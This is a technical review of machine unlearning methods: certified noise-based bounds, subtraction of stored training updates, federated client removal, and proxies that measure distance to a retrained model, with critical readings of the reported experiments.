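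A Newton step allows more deletions because it leaves the model closer to the retrained minimum. Suriyakumar and Wilson show in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* that deleting m of n examples moves the minimum by at most mG/(λn), and that the error after a Newton step is of order m²/n². The added noise increases test loss roughly in proportion to σ√d. To keep that increase small, m/n must be below about 1/√d without the correction, whereas with it only m²/n² must be below that limit, so m/n can reach about 1/d^(1/4).

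Sekhari and colleagues require the loss to be convex, its gradients to be bounded and its Hessian to change gradually. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, they add a penalty on large parameters. For a model with d parameters, the saved Hessian has d² entries, or a trillion when d is a million. They don't know whether the n/d^(1/4) bound can be improved. They prove that for some losses no algorithm can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data, even with full access to the rest. For example, if the task is to estimate the bias of a fair coin and every deletion request concerns a head, the exact average of the remaining flips is a worse estimate than the original one.

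These results don't depend on the path SGD takes, because they assume a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. Their main limitation here is that SGD usually stops before reaching the minimum, and a neural network may have many minima.

Suriyakumar and Wilson obtain the same capacity when requests arrive one at a time, without inverting a new Hessian for each request. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and deleted 5,000 examples, about 40% of the data. Their method was on average 2,611 times faster than retraining and lost little test accuracy, though they fixed the noise level at 0.01.

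Developers often choose settings such as the strength of regularization by cross-validation, on data that may include the examples to be deleted. Retraining without those examples could then change the settings as well as the parameters. Suriyakumar and Wilson also prove that all the approximate methods proposed up to then fail to unlearn in such cases, a failure that better corrections to the parameters would not fix.

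### Measuring each example's effect during training

The bounds so far charge every example for the longest gradient that any example could have. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, use the gradients that actually occurred. Suppose training takes T steps on the full dataset, and unlearning then takes K noisy steps on the retain set. For example i they compute

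Nᵢ = Σₖ c^(T+K−1−k) · η‖∇ℓ(θₖ; xᵢ)‖

where the sum runs over the training steps and c ≤ 1 is the factor by which a shared step shrinks a difference. This is the recursion of Hardt and colleagues with the example's real gradient length in place of G. The noise needed for a given ε and δ is proportional to Nᵢ.

If training itself is deterministic, the owner can update Nᵢ at every step by storing one number per example. Amnesiac unlearning stores, for every logged batch, a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. But Nᵢ only sets the amount of noise, so the K extra steps have to move the model towards the retrained one.

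To delete a group, the owner adds the examples' gradients at each step before measuring the length of the sum. Opposing gradients cancel, so the noise needed to delete a group can grow more slowly than the group's size. If nobody anticipated the group during training, the sum of the individual Nᵢ still gives a valid certificate, but with more noise than necessary.

The main assumption is that no step increases the distance between two models. This holds for smooth convex losses at a suitable learning rate, but not for neural networks in general. If training is also noisy, the gradients become random, and Benarroch and colleagues have a full certificate only for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). They can handle mini-batches used in a fixed cycle, but not randomly drawn ones. The noise level also reveals how influential the deleted example was. Rounding it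 up to one of five preset levels would limit this leak to 2.3 bits in their example and at most double the noise.

The test task was predicting depth in photographs of rooms, using a ridge regression with 1,537 parameters on top of a frozen vision model. Training used 38,400 image patches and took 800 steps, while unlearning took 80 steps. The noise for an individual patch was smaller than the level that covers every patch, by a median factor of 11 and by at least a factor of 2 for 98.9% of patches.

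The loss of accuracy varied just as widely. Without noise, the regression had an error of about 0.7 metres on validation images. At the strict setting of ε = 0.1, the test error after unlearning was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches examined, and 4.5 metres with uniform noise. So deleting some examples barely reduces accuracy, while deleting others reduces it severely even with noise tailored to them. Training for longer increased the final error because Nᵢ kept accumulating.

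In the same experiments, a Newton-step certificate had an ε of about 4,000 when training stopped after 1,000 steps, which guarantees nothing. It became competitive only after 5,000 steps or more, when training was close to the minimum. The per-instance method had an ε between roughly 1 and 10 throughout.

### Certificates for neural networks

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, accept the general smooth bound and try to reduce it by going back in time. The owner trains for T steps of full-batch gradient descent and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. To delete m of the n examples, the owner returns to the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set and adds noise. The checkpoint has already seen the forgotten data, so some influence remains, and the noise has to cover it. In the notation used above, the remaining distance is at most

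(2mG/Λn) · [(1 + ηΛn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηΛ)^K

The bracket bounds how far the original run had diverged by the checkpoint, and the last factor bounds how much the K new steps could enlarge that difference. The bound falls slowly as more steps are rewound, and reaches zero when the whole run is rewound (K = T). With ηΛ = 0.01, T = 1,000 and 1% of the data deleted, rewinding half the run lowers the bound by about 6%, and rewinding 90% lowers it by 42%. The earliest differences have the most time to grow, and they remain in the checkpoint until the rewind reaches them.

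*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) extends the method to SGD. If the loss is convex, the bound is proportional to T − K, the number of training steps not rewound, so rewinding half the run halves it. If the loss is strongly convex, then for a given amount of noise, the number of steps to rewind levels off as training gets longer.

Random batches require much more noise. Mu and Klabjan can bound only the average distance over the random choices, so they divide by δ in the noise formula to get a guarantee that rarely fails. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise is 100,000 times what the same bound would require if it held with certainty.

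Mu and Klabjan tested the original, full-batch method on two tasks, deleting 1% to 2% of the data. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For a small network that predicts long stays from hospital records, the test AUC hardly changed from 0.732. For a larger network (ResNet-18) that classifies gender in photographs of 100 celebrities, the AUC fell from 0.984 to between 0.948 and 0.953, while retraining without noise gave 0.984.

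These results use a fixed noise level of 0.01 to allow comparison between methods, so they do not show how much performance is lost at any particular ε. Mu and Klabjan also treat a larger drop in AUC on the deleted photographs as better unlearning. Retraining lowered that AUC to 0.946. Their method lowered it to between 0.900 and 0.927 at the three rewinds they list, with the lowest value at the longest rewind, which is too far if the goal is to match the retrained model.

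Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, make no assumption about the loss at all. They first shrink the trained parameter vector to a length of at most C₀, so that any two starting models lie within 2C₀ of each other whatever happened in training. They then fine-tune on the retain set, clip every gradient to length C₁ and add noise at each step. Clipping means that a shared step can add at most 2ηC₁ to the difference, whatever the curvature, which is the same limit that replaced exponential growth with linear growth in the hill example. Over T fine-tuning steps, the noise at each one needs a variance of

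σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

With a small enough learning rate, the noise per step shrinks as T grows, but the total noise does not, because T independent draws add up to √T times one draw. At the learning rate Koloskova and colleagues suggest, η = C₀/(C₁T), the total is about twice the noise of their simplest baseline, which perturbs the model once. In exchange, the method can use the retained data to repair the damage between draws. They report better performance than existing baselines, and in practice they use a tighter and more complicated formula. Their certificate uses a reference model of the second kind, which is retrained and then put through the same procedure. Mu and Klabjan regard this as a weaker guarantee.

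Adding noise can erase most of the trained model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) lists settings for a variant that clips the parameters instead of the gradients, on the image dataset CIFAR-100. For ε = 1, each of 40 noisy steps shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most 0.2, then adds noise of 0.1 to every parameter. In a network with a million parameters, that noise has a length of about 100, which is 500 times the maximum length of the clipped vector. The noiseless fine-tuning that follows would start from nearly random weights, so any accuracy it reached would come mostly from training again.

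With much less noise, the certificate only bounds ε by 10⁵, which is no practical guarantee. Even at this noise level, the audit, which tests whether the forget set still affects the model, gave a lower bound of zero on ε. The certified bound may be far above the true ε, or the audit may be too weak to detect the remaining influence.

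## Experiments that subtract stored updates

Amnesiac unlearning comes with no certificate, so the evidence for it is experimental. In most experiments, subtracting the stored updates also damages the model's performance on data that nobody asked to remove, and a short round of further training repairs the damage. Fewer experiments compare the result with a model retrained from scratch.

### The original tests

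Graves and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, which has small colour photographs in 100 classes. They stored only the updates from batches with sensitive data, but a model owner who can't predict which data will have to be deleted must store every update. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so one update takes about 45 megabytes, and storing every update from ten epochs on MNIST in batches of 64 would take about 420 gigabytes.

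On CIFAR-100, after the updates from about 6% of the batches were subtracted, the model immediately stopped recognising the target data. Accuracy on the other data also dropped clearly, but recovered after a little training on the retain set. On MNIST, accuracy on the other data dropped only slightly. In a separate test that removed more and more batches, averaged over ten runs, test accuracy stayed near its original level with 1% or less of the batches removed and fell quickly beyond that.

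They also ran a membership inference attack against a set of individual CIFAR-100 images. Its recall, the share of those images that the attack identified as training data, fell from 0.975 to 0 as soon as they subtracted the updates. Recall took one epoch to reach zero with their other method, which trains the model on random wrong labels for the target images, and three epochs with "naive retraining".

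The name of this last baseline is misleading, because Graves and colleagues continued training the same model on the retain set instead of starting a new one. On CIFAR-100, that model still recognised about 40% of the target data after ten epochs. No model in the study was trained from scratch without the target data, so the results can't show how close subtraction comes to retraining. Graves and colleagues also warn that accuracy and attack success do not measure how much information about the data remains.

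A recall of zero is also ambiguous, because the attack relies on the kind of prediction a model makes on its training data, and a badly damaged model may make no such predictions about anything. The published recall values are consistent with a target set of 119 images, of which the attack found 116 before the subtraction. If those images were spread at random over batches of 64, subtraction removed about 14% of the updates, well above the level at which accuracy starts to fall. This estimate is a guess, since Graves and colleagues give no batch size.

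### How many batches a request touches

A limit of 1% sounds generous until one works out how few records it allows. Suppose the owner wants to remove k of n records, and shuffling spreads them at random over batches of size B. A batch escapes only if none of its B places holds one of the k records, so the share of steps touched is about

1 − (1 − k/n)^B

For 60,000 records in batches of 64, this gives:

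| Records removed | Share of the data | Share of steps touched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| 650 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 6,000 | 10% | 99.9% |

Deleting ten scattered records is enough to reach the 1% limit on subtracted updates. Deleting about 1% of the data means subtracting half of all training updates, and deleting one digit class out of ten means subtracting nearly all of them, which returns the network close to its random starting point.

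Most of what the owner subtracts comes from retained records, which usually make up 63 of the 64 records in a forgotten record's batch. If the owner reshuffles the data every epoch, those ten deletions cause about 10% of the retained records to lose at least one of their ten contributions over ten epochs. If the batches stay the same, only about 1% of the retained records are affected, but they lose all ten contributions.

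The formula also makes it unclear how the class deletions worked. A CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the data and would appear in 47% of the steps if batches of 64 were randomly shuffled. If the 6% in the CIFAR-100 test refers to a whole class, then either each batch held only about six images or the class was concentrated in a few batches.

*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) suggests placing records that are likely to be deleted in the same batches, which would help. It also describes a version that stores one sum per batch over all epochs, which would cut storage in the MNIST example from 420 gigabytes to about 42. This approach requires fixed batches and a good guess about who will ask for deletion. If a batch contains only forgotten records, subtracting its updates does not directly remove the contributions of retained records, but the batch's effect on later updates remains.

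### Subtraction beside a model trained from scratch

*Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (Becker and Liebig, 2022) compares subtraction with retraining. Becker and Liebig trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, for 50 epochs in batches of 32. They then removed between 1 and 100 images of the digit 3, both by subtracting stored updates and by retraining from the same initial parameters. They repeated this for 20 initialisations. The table gives mean accuracies and the share of training steps whose batches contained removed images, calculated from the batch size.

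| Images removed | Steps touched | Remaining data, subtraction | Remaining data, retraining | Removed images, subtraction | Removed images, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 60% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 28% | 19% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 25 | 56% | 16% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| 50 | 81% | 11% | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| 100 | 97% | 13% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Removing a single image lowered the model's accuracy on the other 999 by 40 points. With ten removed, the model did little better than the 10% or so expected from guessing. Results for one image had a standard deviation of 21 points across initialisations.

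The retrained model still recognised all ten removed images because it had seen 90 other 3s, while the subtracted model recognised none of them. Failure on the removed images is therefore a misleading test of whether subtraction reproduces retraining, as it was for the deleted cat photograph.

Attack success is misleading in the same way. Becker and Liebig found that a membership inference attack became less confident about the removed images after subtraction, and less confident still as they removed more, but by then the model could classify almost nothing. They also observed that the more images they removed, the closer the model came to its untrained state, as one would expect when nearly every step contains a removed image.

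On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, subtracting the updates for one image reduced the network's accuracy to chance. This is weaker evidence, because the original network had only 26% test accuracy. The small training sets make both results extreme, since one image in 1,000 is used in a far larger share of the training steps than one in 60,000. But the results show that subtraction can fail even when only one record is removed.

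### Subtracting part of each update

If subtracting whole updates removes too much, an owner could subtract part of each one. In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2025) set a chosen fraction of each layer's stored update to zero and subtract the rest, a method they call partial amnesiac unlearning. They prune the early layers, which learn general features, most heavily, typically discarding 90% of the entries in the first layers and 40% to 50% in the last. On average, the method needs 75% less storage.

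The experiments removed one class from each of four datasets, using three networks per dataset, and compared accuracy on the remaining classes without fine-tuning afterwards. In every case the unlearned model had zero accuracy on the removed class. Four of the twelve dataset-network pairs are shown here. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and OrganAMNIST contains medical scans.

| Dataset and network | Retraining | Full subtraction | Partial subtraction |
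|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-9 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 73.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.2% | 17.2% | 89.6% |
| OrganAMNIST, ViT-Large | 86.8% | 15.2% | 85.0% |

Across all twelve pairs, full subtraction scored 24 to 75 points below retraining. Partial subtraction came within 3 points of retraining in ten pairs and scored 3.6 and 6.4 points below it in the other two.

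Subtraction can damage accuracy on some digits far more than on others, which an average does not show. Fully subtracting the stored updates for the digit 3 from a small MNIST network left accuracy at 99.6% on 9s but 0.4% on 7s. The partial method kept accuracy on 7s at 90.8%.

Gogineni and Nadimi also varied the share of affected batches from 2% to 10%. Full subtraction did more damage as the share rose, on all four datasets, while partial subtraction did much less. Choosing the discarded entries at random worked better than discarding the smallest entries in each layer or across the whole network. They attribute this to the largest entries carrying important features of the retained classes. A simpler reason may be that random pruning moves the model much less. A random quarter of an update's entries has about a quarter of its squared length, while the largest quarter has about 72% if the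 entries follow a bell curve.

The strong accuracy figures don't establish that the partial method approximates retraining. Gogineni and Nadimi pruned as far as they could while keeping accuracy on the removed class at zero. That criterion is sensible for a whole class, because a model that never saw a 3 won't predict one, but Becker and Liebig's retrained models show that it would be wrong for ten scattered images. The pruning rule also doesn't depend on the later training steps, which determine how much of an update is still in the model.

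### Subtracting a client

In federated learning, many clients (phones or hospitals, say) train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, every client trains the current model on its own data and sends back the change in parameters, and a server adds the average of these changes to the model. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, remove a client by subtracting its share of every past average from the final model:

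M′ = M − (1/N) Σₜ Δₜ

where N is the number of clients and Δₜ is the departing client's update in round t.

In federated learning, each client's update is computed from only that client's data, so subtracting it does not remove anyone else's contribution, as subtracting the update from a mixed batch would. The remaining error is path dependence, because the other clients' later updates were computed from a model that the subtracted update had already changed. Wu, Zhu and Mitra call this error "skew" and expect it to grow with the number of rounds after a change.

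The implicit baseline for their formula is a run in which the client took part but always returned a zero update. They considered dividing by N − 1 instead, as if the client had never joined, but this would enlarge every other client's past update and add to the skew. The retrained models in their experiments leave the client out, so a small mismatch in step size remains.

In each test the departing client was an attacker who had planted a backdoor, a small pattern of pixels that makes the model misclassify any image containing it. The tests used ten clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five for GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images.

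| Test accuracy | Original | After subtraction | After repair | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 52.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 10.0% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.0% | 3.9% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

The backdoor worked on at least 99% of attempts before subtraction and on none afterwards. Wu, Zhu and Mitra also tried the subtraction after each round of MNIST training. The model's accuracy after subtraction never exceeded 60%, and it fell slightly as the number of rounds increased.

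A one-parameter model suggests why removing a tenth of each round can do so much harm. Suppose nine clients have the target w = 0 and the tenth has the target w = 1. Training starts at w = 0, and each client moves halfway to its target in every round. The average settles at 0.1, where the tenth client adds 0.045 in each round and the other nine together subtract 0.045. After 20 rounds, the tenth client's stored updates sum to 0.91. Subtracting them from 0.1 gives −0.81, whereas retraining without that client would leave w at 0. After 40 rounds, subtraction gives −1.71, while the unmodified model is still only 0.1 from the retrained value.

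Subtraction removes all of the departing client's updates but keeps the parts of other clients' updates that counteracted them, and both totals grow with every round. The effect is probably strong when an attacker's data contradicts everyone else's. It can also occur in ordinary training when a batch recurs in every epoch, which may help explain why removing one image did so much damage after 50 epochs. The effect should be weaker when the model can fit all the data at once, since the updates then shrink towards zero.

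*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a later and larger study by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, reports averages over five runs for eight pairs of dataset and model. Subtraction cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.1% to 32.9% with one network. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 93.6%, a far smaller drop than in the first paper. When clients fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews, accuracy fell by just 0.8 points. The size of the drop evidently depends on the training setup, even when the dataset and fraction of clients are the same. The method needs little storage, because the server has to keep only one running sum per client.

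### What repair restores

Retraining produces an accurate model without any repair, so a large loss of accuracy after subtraction is direct evidence that the subtracted model is far from the retrained one. Restoring its accuracy, however, does not show that it now matches the retrained model.

The usual repair is to fine-tune on the retain set, which redoes a little of what retraining would do by computing new gradients at the parameters left by the subtraction. This corrects errors that raise the loss on the retained data. Errors in directions where that loss is nearly flat can survive a short repair almost unchanged, and they may still affect predictions on other inputs, including the forgotten examples.

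Servers in federated learning often have no access to the retained data. Both federated papers use distillation to repair the damaged model, training it to copy the original model's predictions on separate, unlabelled data. On MNIST, accuracy recovered within five epochs. The backdoor did not come back, because the unlabelled images did not contain its trigger pattern. Wu, Zhu and Mitra take this as support for privacy too, but that inference is weaker. The original model learned from the departing client's data, and if those data shaped its predictions on ordinary images, distillation teaches the same predictions to the repaired model.

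The recovered accuracy is weak evidence about the subtraction. As a control in the later study, Wu, Zhu and colleagues also distilled the original model into a randomly initialised network, with no subtraction. This network reached 98.7% on MNIST, the same as subtraction followed by repair. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.6%, against 84.8% for the subtracted model after repair. The subtracted model therefore still held something useful for the repair, even though its accuracy beforehand was 32.9%.

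Subtracting updates before further training weakened the backdoor more than further training alone. When the remaining clients continued training the original model, the backdoor still worked on 76% to 100% of attempts. When the same clients continued training after subtraction, its success rate fell below 8% on every task. This agrees with the CIFAR-100 result of Graves and colleagues, where ten epochs of further training left much of the target data recognisable.

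Repair can also remove behavior that retraining would keep. In one test, four attackers each planted a different backdoor, and the server removed only the first attacker. The other three backdoors worked as well as before after subtraction, but mostly stopped working after distillation. A defender would welcome this, but a model retrained without the first attacker should still have learned those three backdoors, because the other attackers' data was still in the retain set.

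Conversely, the retrained model may have learned something that the original never did. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves this for a constructed dataset. A model trained on all the data relies on a shortcut, but leaving out an arbitrarily small part of the data makes the shortcut negligible and leads the model to learn a feature that the full model lacks. Subtracting updates cannot add that feature. Fine-tuning on the retain set might, if it runs long enough and learning the feature still lowers the retained loss. This is harder with distillation, because the teacher lacks the feature too.

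Brief recovery steps remain common, and the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists them under a family of methods that negate or perturb parameters. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test than accuracy. It compares the predicted probabilities of the unlearned model with those of a model retrained from scratch, and reports the largest total difference on any forgotten example. Two models can have the same accuracy but differ widely on this measure, for instance if one assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right class and the other 0.4.

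## Experiments that measure the distance to a retrained model

A model can regain its accuracy while its parameters remain far from those of a retrained model. The direct test is to retrain without the removed data and measure the distance between the two models' parameters, called the verification error. Thudi and colleagues did this in 2021 and 2022 for two image classifiers and a small language model, removing one batch at a time. The error grew as training continued after the removed batch. It correlated closely with a formula that needs no retraining, but barely with the results of a membership inference attack.

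They measure parameters because two networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs on any fixed set of inputs. They prove, under some assumptions about the numerical noise in training, that a small average verification error keeps the distribution of unlearned models close to that of retrained ones. The proof covers only corrections determined by the starting parameters and the order of the data.

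### Training as two sums

The derivation expresses every step of training in terms of θ₀. Let gᵢ and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of batch i's loss at θ₀. After t steps,

θₜ ≈ θ₀ − η Σ gᵢ + Σ f(i)

f(i) = −η Hᵢ (−η Σ gⱼ + Σ f(j))

where the sums inside f(i) run over the steps before i, and f(0) = 0. The first sum ignores the order of the batches, and the second corrects for it. The bracket in f(i) estimates how far the earlier steps had moved the parameters by step i.

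In the earlier one-parameter example (targets 1, 4 and 2, a start at w = 0 and η = 0.5), the gradients at the start are −1, −4 and −2. The first sum alone would take w to 3.5. The second sum adds −0.25 and −1.125, which brings w to 2.125, its value at the end of the original run.

Single gradient unlearning corrects only the first sum. To remove b1, it adds 0.5 × (−4) to 2.125, which gives 0.125, whereas retraining gives 1.25. The error of −1.125 is b1's whole contribution to the second sum. Subtracting the stored update gives a slightly smaller error here, −0.875, because that update already reflected the displacement caused by b0.

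Thudi and colleagues estimate how much computation it would take to correct the second sum too. Its terms are of order η², and each is one batch's Hessian times an earlier batch's gradient. A batch that occurs once in t steps appears in t − 1 of these terms, paired once with each of the other steps. Each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, so with one example per batch, computing them all takes about as much as training. For batches of B examples, they estimate that it takes 1/B as much computation as training.

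This count may be too low or too high. Finding how a later batch responded to the removed gradient requires the whole batch's Hessian, so 1/B looks too low. But the expansion evaluates every Hessian at θ₀, so an example's product is the same in every epoch, and an owner could compute it once and reuse it. For a run of many epochs, the η² terms might then take a few epochs' work instead of the whole run's. Qiao and colleagues can't reuse products this way because they expand around the parameters that the run visited, but their approximation doesn't have to hold all the way back to θ₀.

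### The unlearning error

Since single gradient unlearning leaves the second sum in place, Thudi and colleagues use an estimate of that sum's length as a proxy for verification error. They call it the unlearning error:

e = η² · (‖θₜ − θ₀‖/t) · σ_avg · (t² − t)/2

- η² is the same factor as in η²H₂g₁, the error after one later step.
- ‖θₜ − θ₀‖/t is the net distance moved per step, which replaces the individual gradients.
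- σ_avg is the largest singular value of the Hessian, averaged over the steps. It measures curvature in the most sharply curved direction.
- (t² − t)/2 is the number of pairs of steps, and in each pair the earlier step can change the later one's gradient.

The factor of η² seems to be wrong. The parameters move by about η times the sum of the gradients, so replacing gradients with distance moved should cancel one η and leave η. This doesn't affect comparisons between runs with the same learning rate, but it would distort comparisons between learning rates.

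The formula also gives the same value regardless of which batches are removed or how many. It covers all (t² − t)/2 pairs, although removing one batch affects only t − 1 of them. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner can compute e before unlearning anything. For the same reason, e cannot confirm that a deletion took place. *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (2024) nevertheless presents the proxy as a way to verify approximate unlearning without retraining.

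Keeping only the η² terms is hard to justify for long runs. Thudi and colleagues argue that these terms dominate because η is small, but the number of terms at each higher order grows faster with t. Suppose a model has one parameter with ηh = 0.01, and every batch has the same loss. After 1,000 steps, the parameter has moved 100 times the first update. The first sum gives 1,000 times the first update, the η² terms subtract 4,995 and the η³ terms add 16,617. The full series sums to 100, but its first few terms do not approximate it. If e works for networks trained over thousands of steps, it is probably not because the expansion is accurate.

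### What the tests removed, and where they took the gradient

Each test starts from a model that has trained for N steps. The original run continues for t more steps, and the retrained run takes the same steps without the first one, so the removed batch always has as many steps after it as possible. When N is above zero, the starting model may well have seen the removed batch's examples in earlier epochs, and both runs keep whatever it learned from them. These experiments therefore measure the effect of skipping one training step, which is a smaller change than deleting a batch of data from all of training.

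To match the derivation, Thudi and colleagues trained the image classifiers with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, without momentum or data augmentation. Their ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the code they started from, which uses both, reaches 93%.

The paper gives two different formulas for the correction. The formula in the derivation evaluates the correcting gradient at θ₀. The formula in the description of the tests adds η/B times the removed batch's gradient at the final parameters, which is one step of gradient ascent. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also interprets the method as gradient ascent from the trained model. The second formula could be a misprint, but if the experiments followed it, they did not test the derived method.

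For the batch removed here, the first formula would amount to amnesiac unlearning, because that batch's update was the first after the starting point and the original run used its gradient at the starting parameters. Thudi and colleagues tested amnesiac unlearning separately and found similar correlations, so their conclusion about the proxy probably holds under either formula.

The proof about distributions is less secure. The paper acknowledges that it does not cover amnesiac unlearning, which uses gradients from intermediate parameters and so brings in numerical noise from training. A gradient at the final parameters also brings in this noise.

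### How closely the proxy follows the distance

The table gives the correlation between unlearning error and verification error for each comparison. VGG-19 is another image classifier, and DistilBERT was fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. The penalty limits how far training moves the parameters.

| What varied | Model and data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, from a random start | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.934 |
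| Steps, after 80 epochs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.967 |
| Strength of the penalty | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Strength of the penalty | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of the penalty | DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.998 |
| 160 training setups | Both classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 |
| 160 training setups | Both classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 |
| 104 setups, amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-10 | 0.91 |
| 104 setups, amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |

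(The 160 and 104 setups are totals across the two datasets.)

The first two correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities rise as training continues, and any two steadily rising quantities correlate strongly. The number of steps alone might have correlated as strongly as e did. The mixed setups are a better test because they also vary the batch size, the architecture and the amount of earlier training.

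Thudi and colleagues found that e grew almost linearly with the number of steps, and the correlation implies that verification error grew roughly linearly too. The effect of skipping one batch therefore increased over five epochs, but far more slowly than the exponential growth that the general smooth bound permits. In a strongly convex problem, the error would have stopped growing. Part of the increase may be numerical noise, since training twice on the same data in the same order can give different final parameters.

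Even where e correlates highly with the verification error, it doesn't measure the distance to the retrained model. For DistilBERT without the penalty, e was 85.1, about twenty times the verification error of 4.35. The correlations also don't show that the correction helped, which would require comparing the verification error with the distance from the original, uncorrected model to the retrained one.

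Later work has mostly reused the formula instead of testing it. Jia and colleagues extend it to pruned networks, in which many parameters are fixed at zero. Only the remaining parameters can move, so the bound on the error shrinks as pruning increases. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, approximate methods come closer to retraining on pruned models, but they measure closeness by accuracy and attack success. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) adapts the approximation to another problem, updating the choice of which parameters to prune after a deletion. It finds that the outputs of this shortcut differ more from those of pruning again from scratch as more parameters are pruned. Neither comparison shows whether e predicts verification error in larger models.

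### A penalty on spread-out predictions

If e is a good proxy, training that lowers e should make later unlearning more accurate. Training for fewer steps lowers e but also makes the model less accurate. Ordinary weight decay gave no consistent benefit and often raised e. For a ResNet-18 starting from random parameters, e rose from 148 without weight decay to 2,093 at the strongest setting. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

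Thudi and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss, equal to the standard deviation of the model's output scores times a strength γ. A classifier gives every class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Without a penalty, the loss on an example keeps falling as the right class's score rises further above the others, so training keeps moving the parameters. The penalty counters this by raising the loss as the scores spread apart. For a linear model with two classes and equal starting weights, they show that the shortest distance to a minimum of the loss is proportional to the remaining gap between the scores.

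In experiments on ResNet-18, the penalty sharply reduced the distance moved and left σ_avg almost unchanged. The results for DistilBERT are below. The last column gives the correct-class probability that minimises the penalised loss on a single example, and is not from the paper.

| γ | Unlearning error | Verification error | Test accuracy | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.10 | 4.35 | 92.13% | 100% |
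| 0.1 | 71.73 | 3.43 | 92.38% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 31.98 | 1.57 | 92.71% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 8.91 | 0.57 | 92.09% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 5.60 | 0.43 | 87.22% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.57 | 0.48 | 84.99% | 50% |

At γ = 1, the verification error is less than a seventh of its original size, and accuracy is the same to within 0.1 points. The last column suggests a loss of confidence that accuracy doesn't measure. With two classes, the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, and the penalised loss on one example is lowest when the right class gets a probability of 1 − γ/2. At γ = 1 and above, it is lowest when the scores are equal. A prediction counts as correct even if the right class is only barely ahead, so the model could keep its accuracy while losing nearly all its confidence. Training on many examples won't reach this minimum exactly, but anyone who needs reliable probabilities from the model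 should check them before using the penalty.

A smaller verification error also doesn't mean that unlearning removed a larger share of the batch's effect. If the penalty makes every batch move the parameters less, the error will shrink even when the share removed stays the same.

The CIFAR-10 models tolerated the penalty less well. After ten epochs of earlier training, γ = 10 lowered e for ResNet-18 from 132 to 91 and accuracy from 77.1% to 69.1%. At γ = 20, e fell to 11.5 and accuracy to 34.7%, too low for the model to be useful. VGG-19 did better at γ = 5, where e fell by 20% and accuracy by half a point, but it also collapsed at γ = 20. After 30 epochs of earlier training, γ = 5 lowered its e by only 4%. DistilBERT may have tolerated the penalty much better because it was already pretrained and had only two classes to separate.

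### Attack scores and distance

Thudi and colleagues also checked whether a membership inference attack could replace the comparison with a retrained model. They produced 27 sets of three models. Each set contained an original model, one corrected by amnesiac unlearning and one retrained without the data. The sets differed in training length, batch size, learning rate and other settings. For each set, they used the unlearned model to compute the removed example's privacy risk score, an estimate of how likely the example is to have been in the training data.

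If a lower score meant that the unlearned model was closer to the retrained one, the score would rise with verification error. The correlation between them was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. With so few models, neither value is clearly different from zero, and the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a model owner could not use the score to judge distance, which matters for amnesiac unlearning because the evidence for it came partly from attack results.

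The score should be only weakly linked to verification error, because it depends on the model's output for one example, while verification error depends on every parameter. An attack may also wrongly flag the example as training data for the retrained model, in which case a lower score on the unlearned model would be further from the target. Comparing the two models' scores would be fairer than using the unlearned model's score alone.

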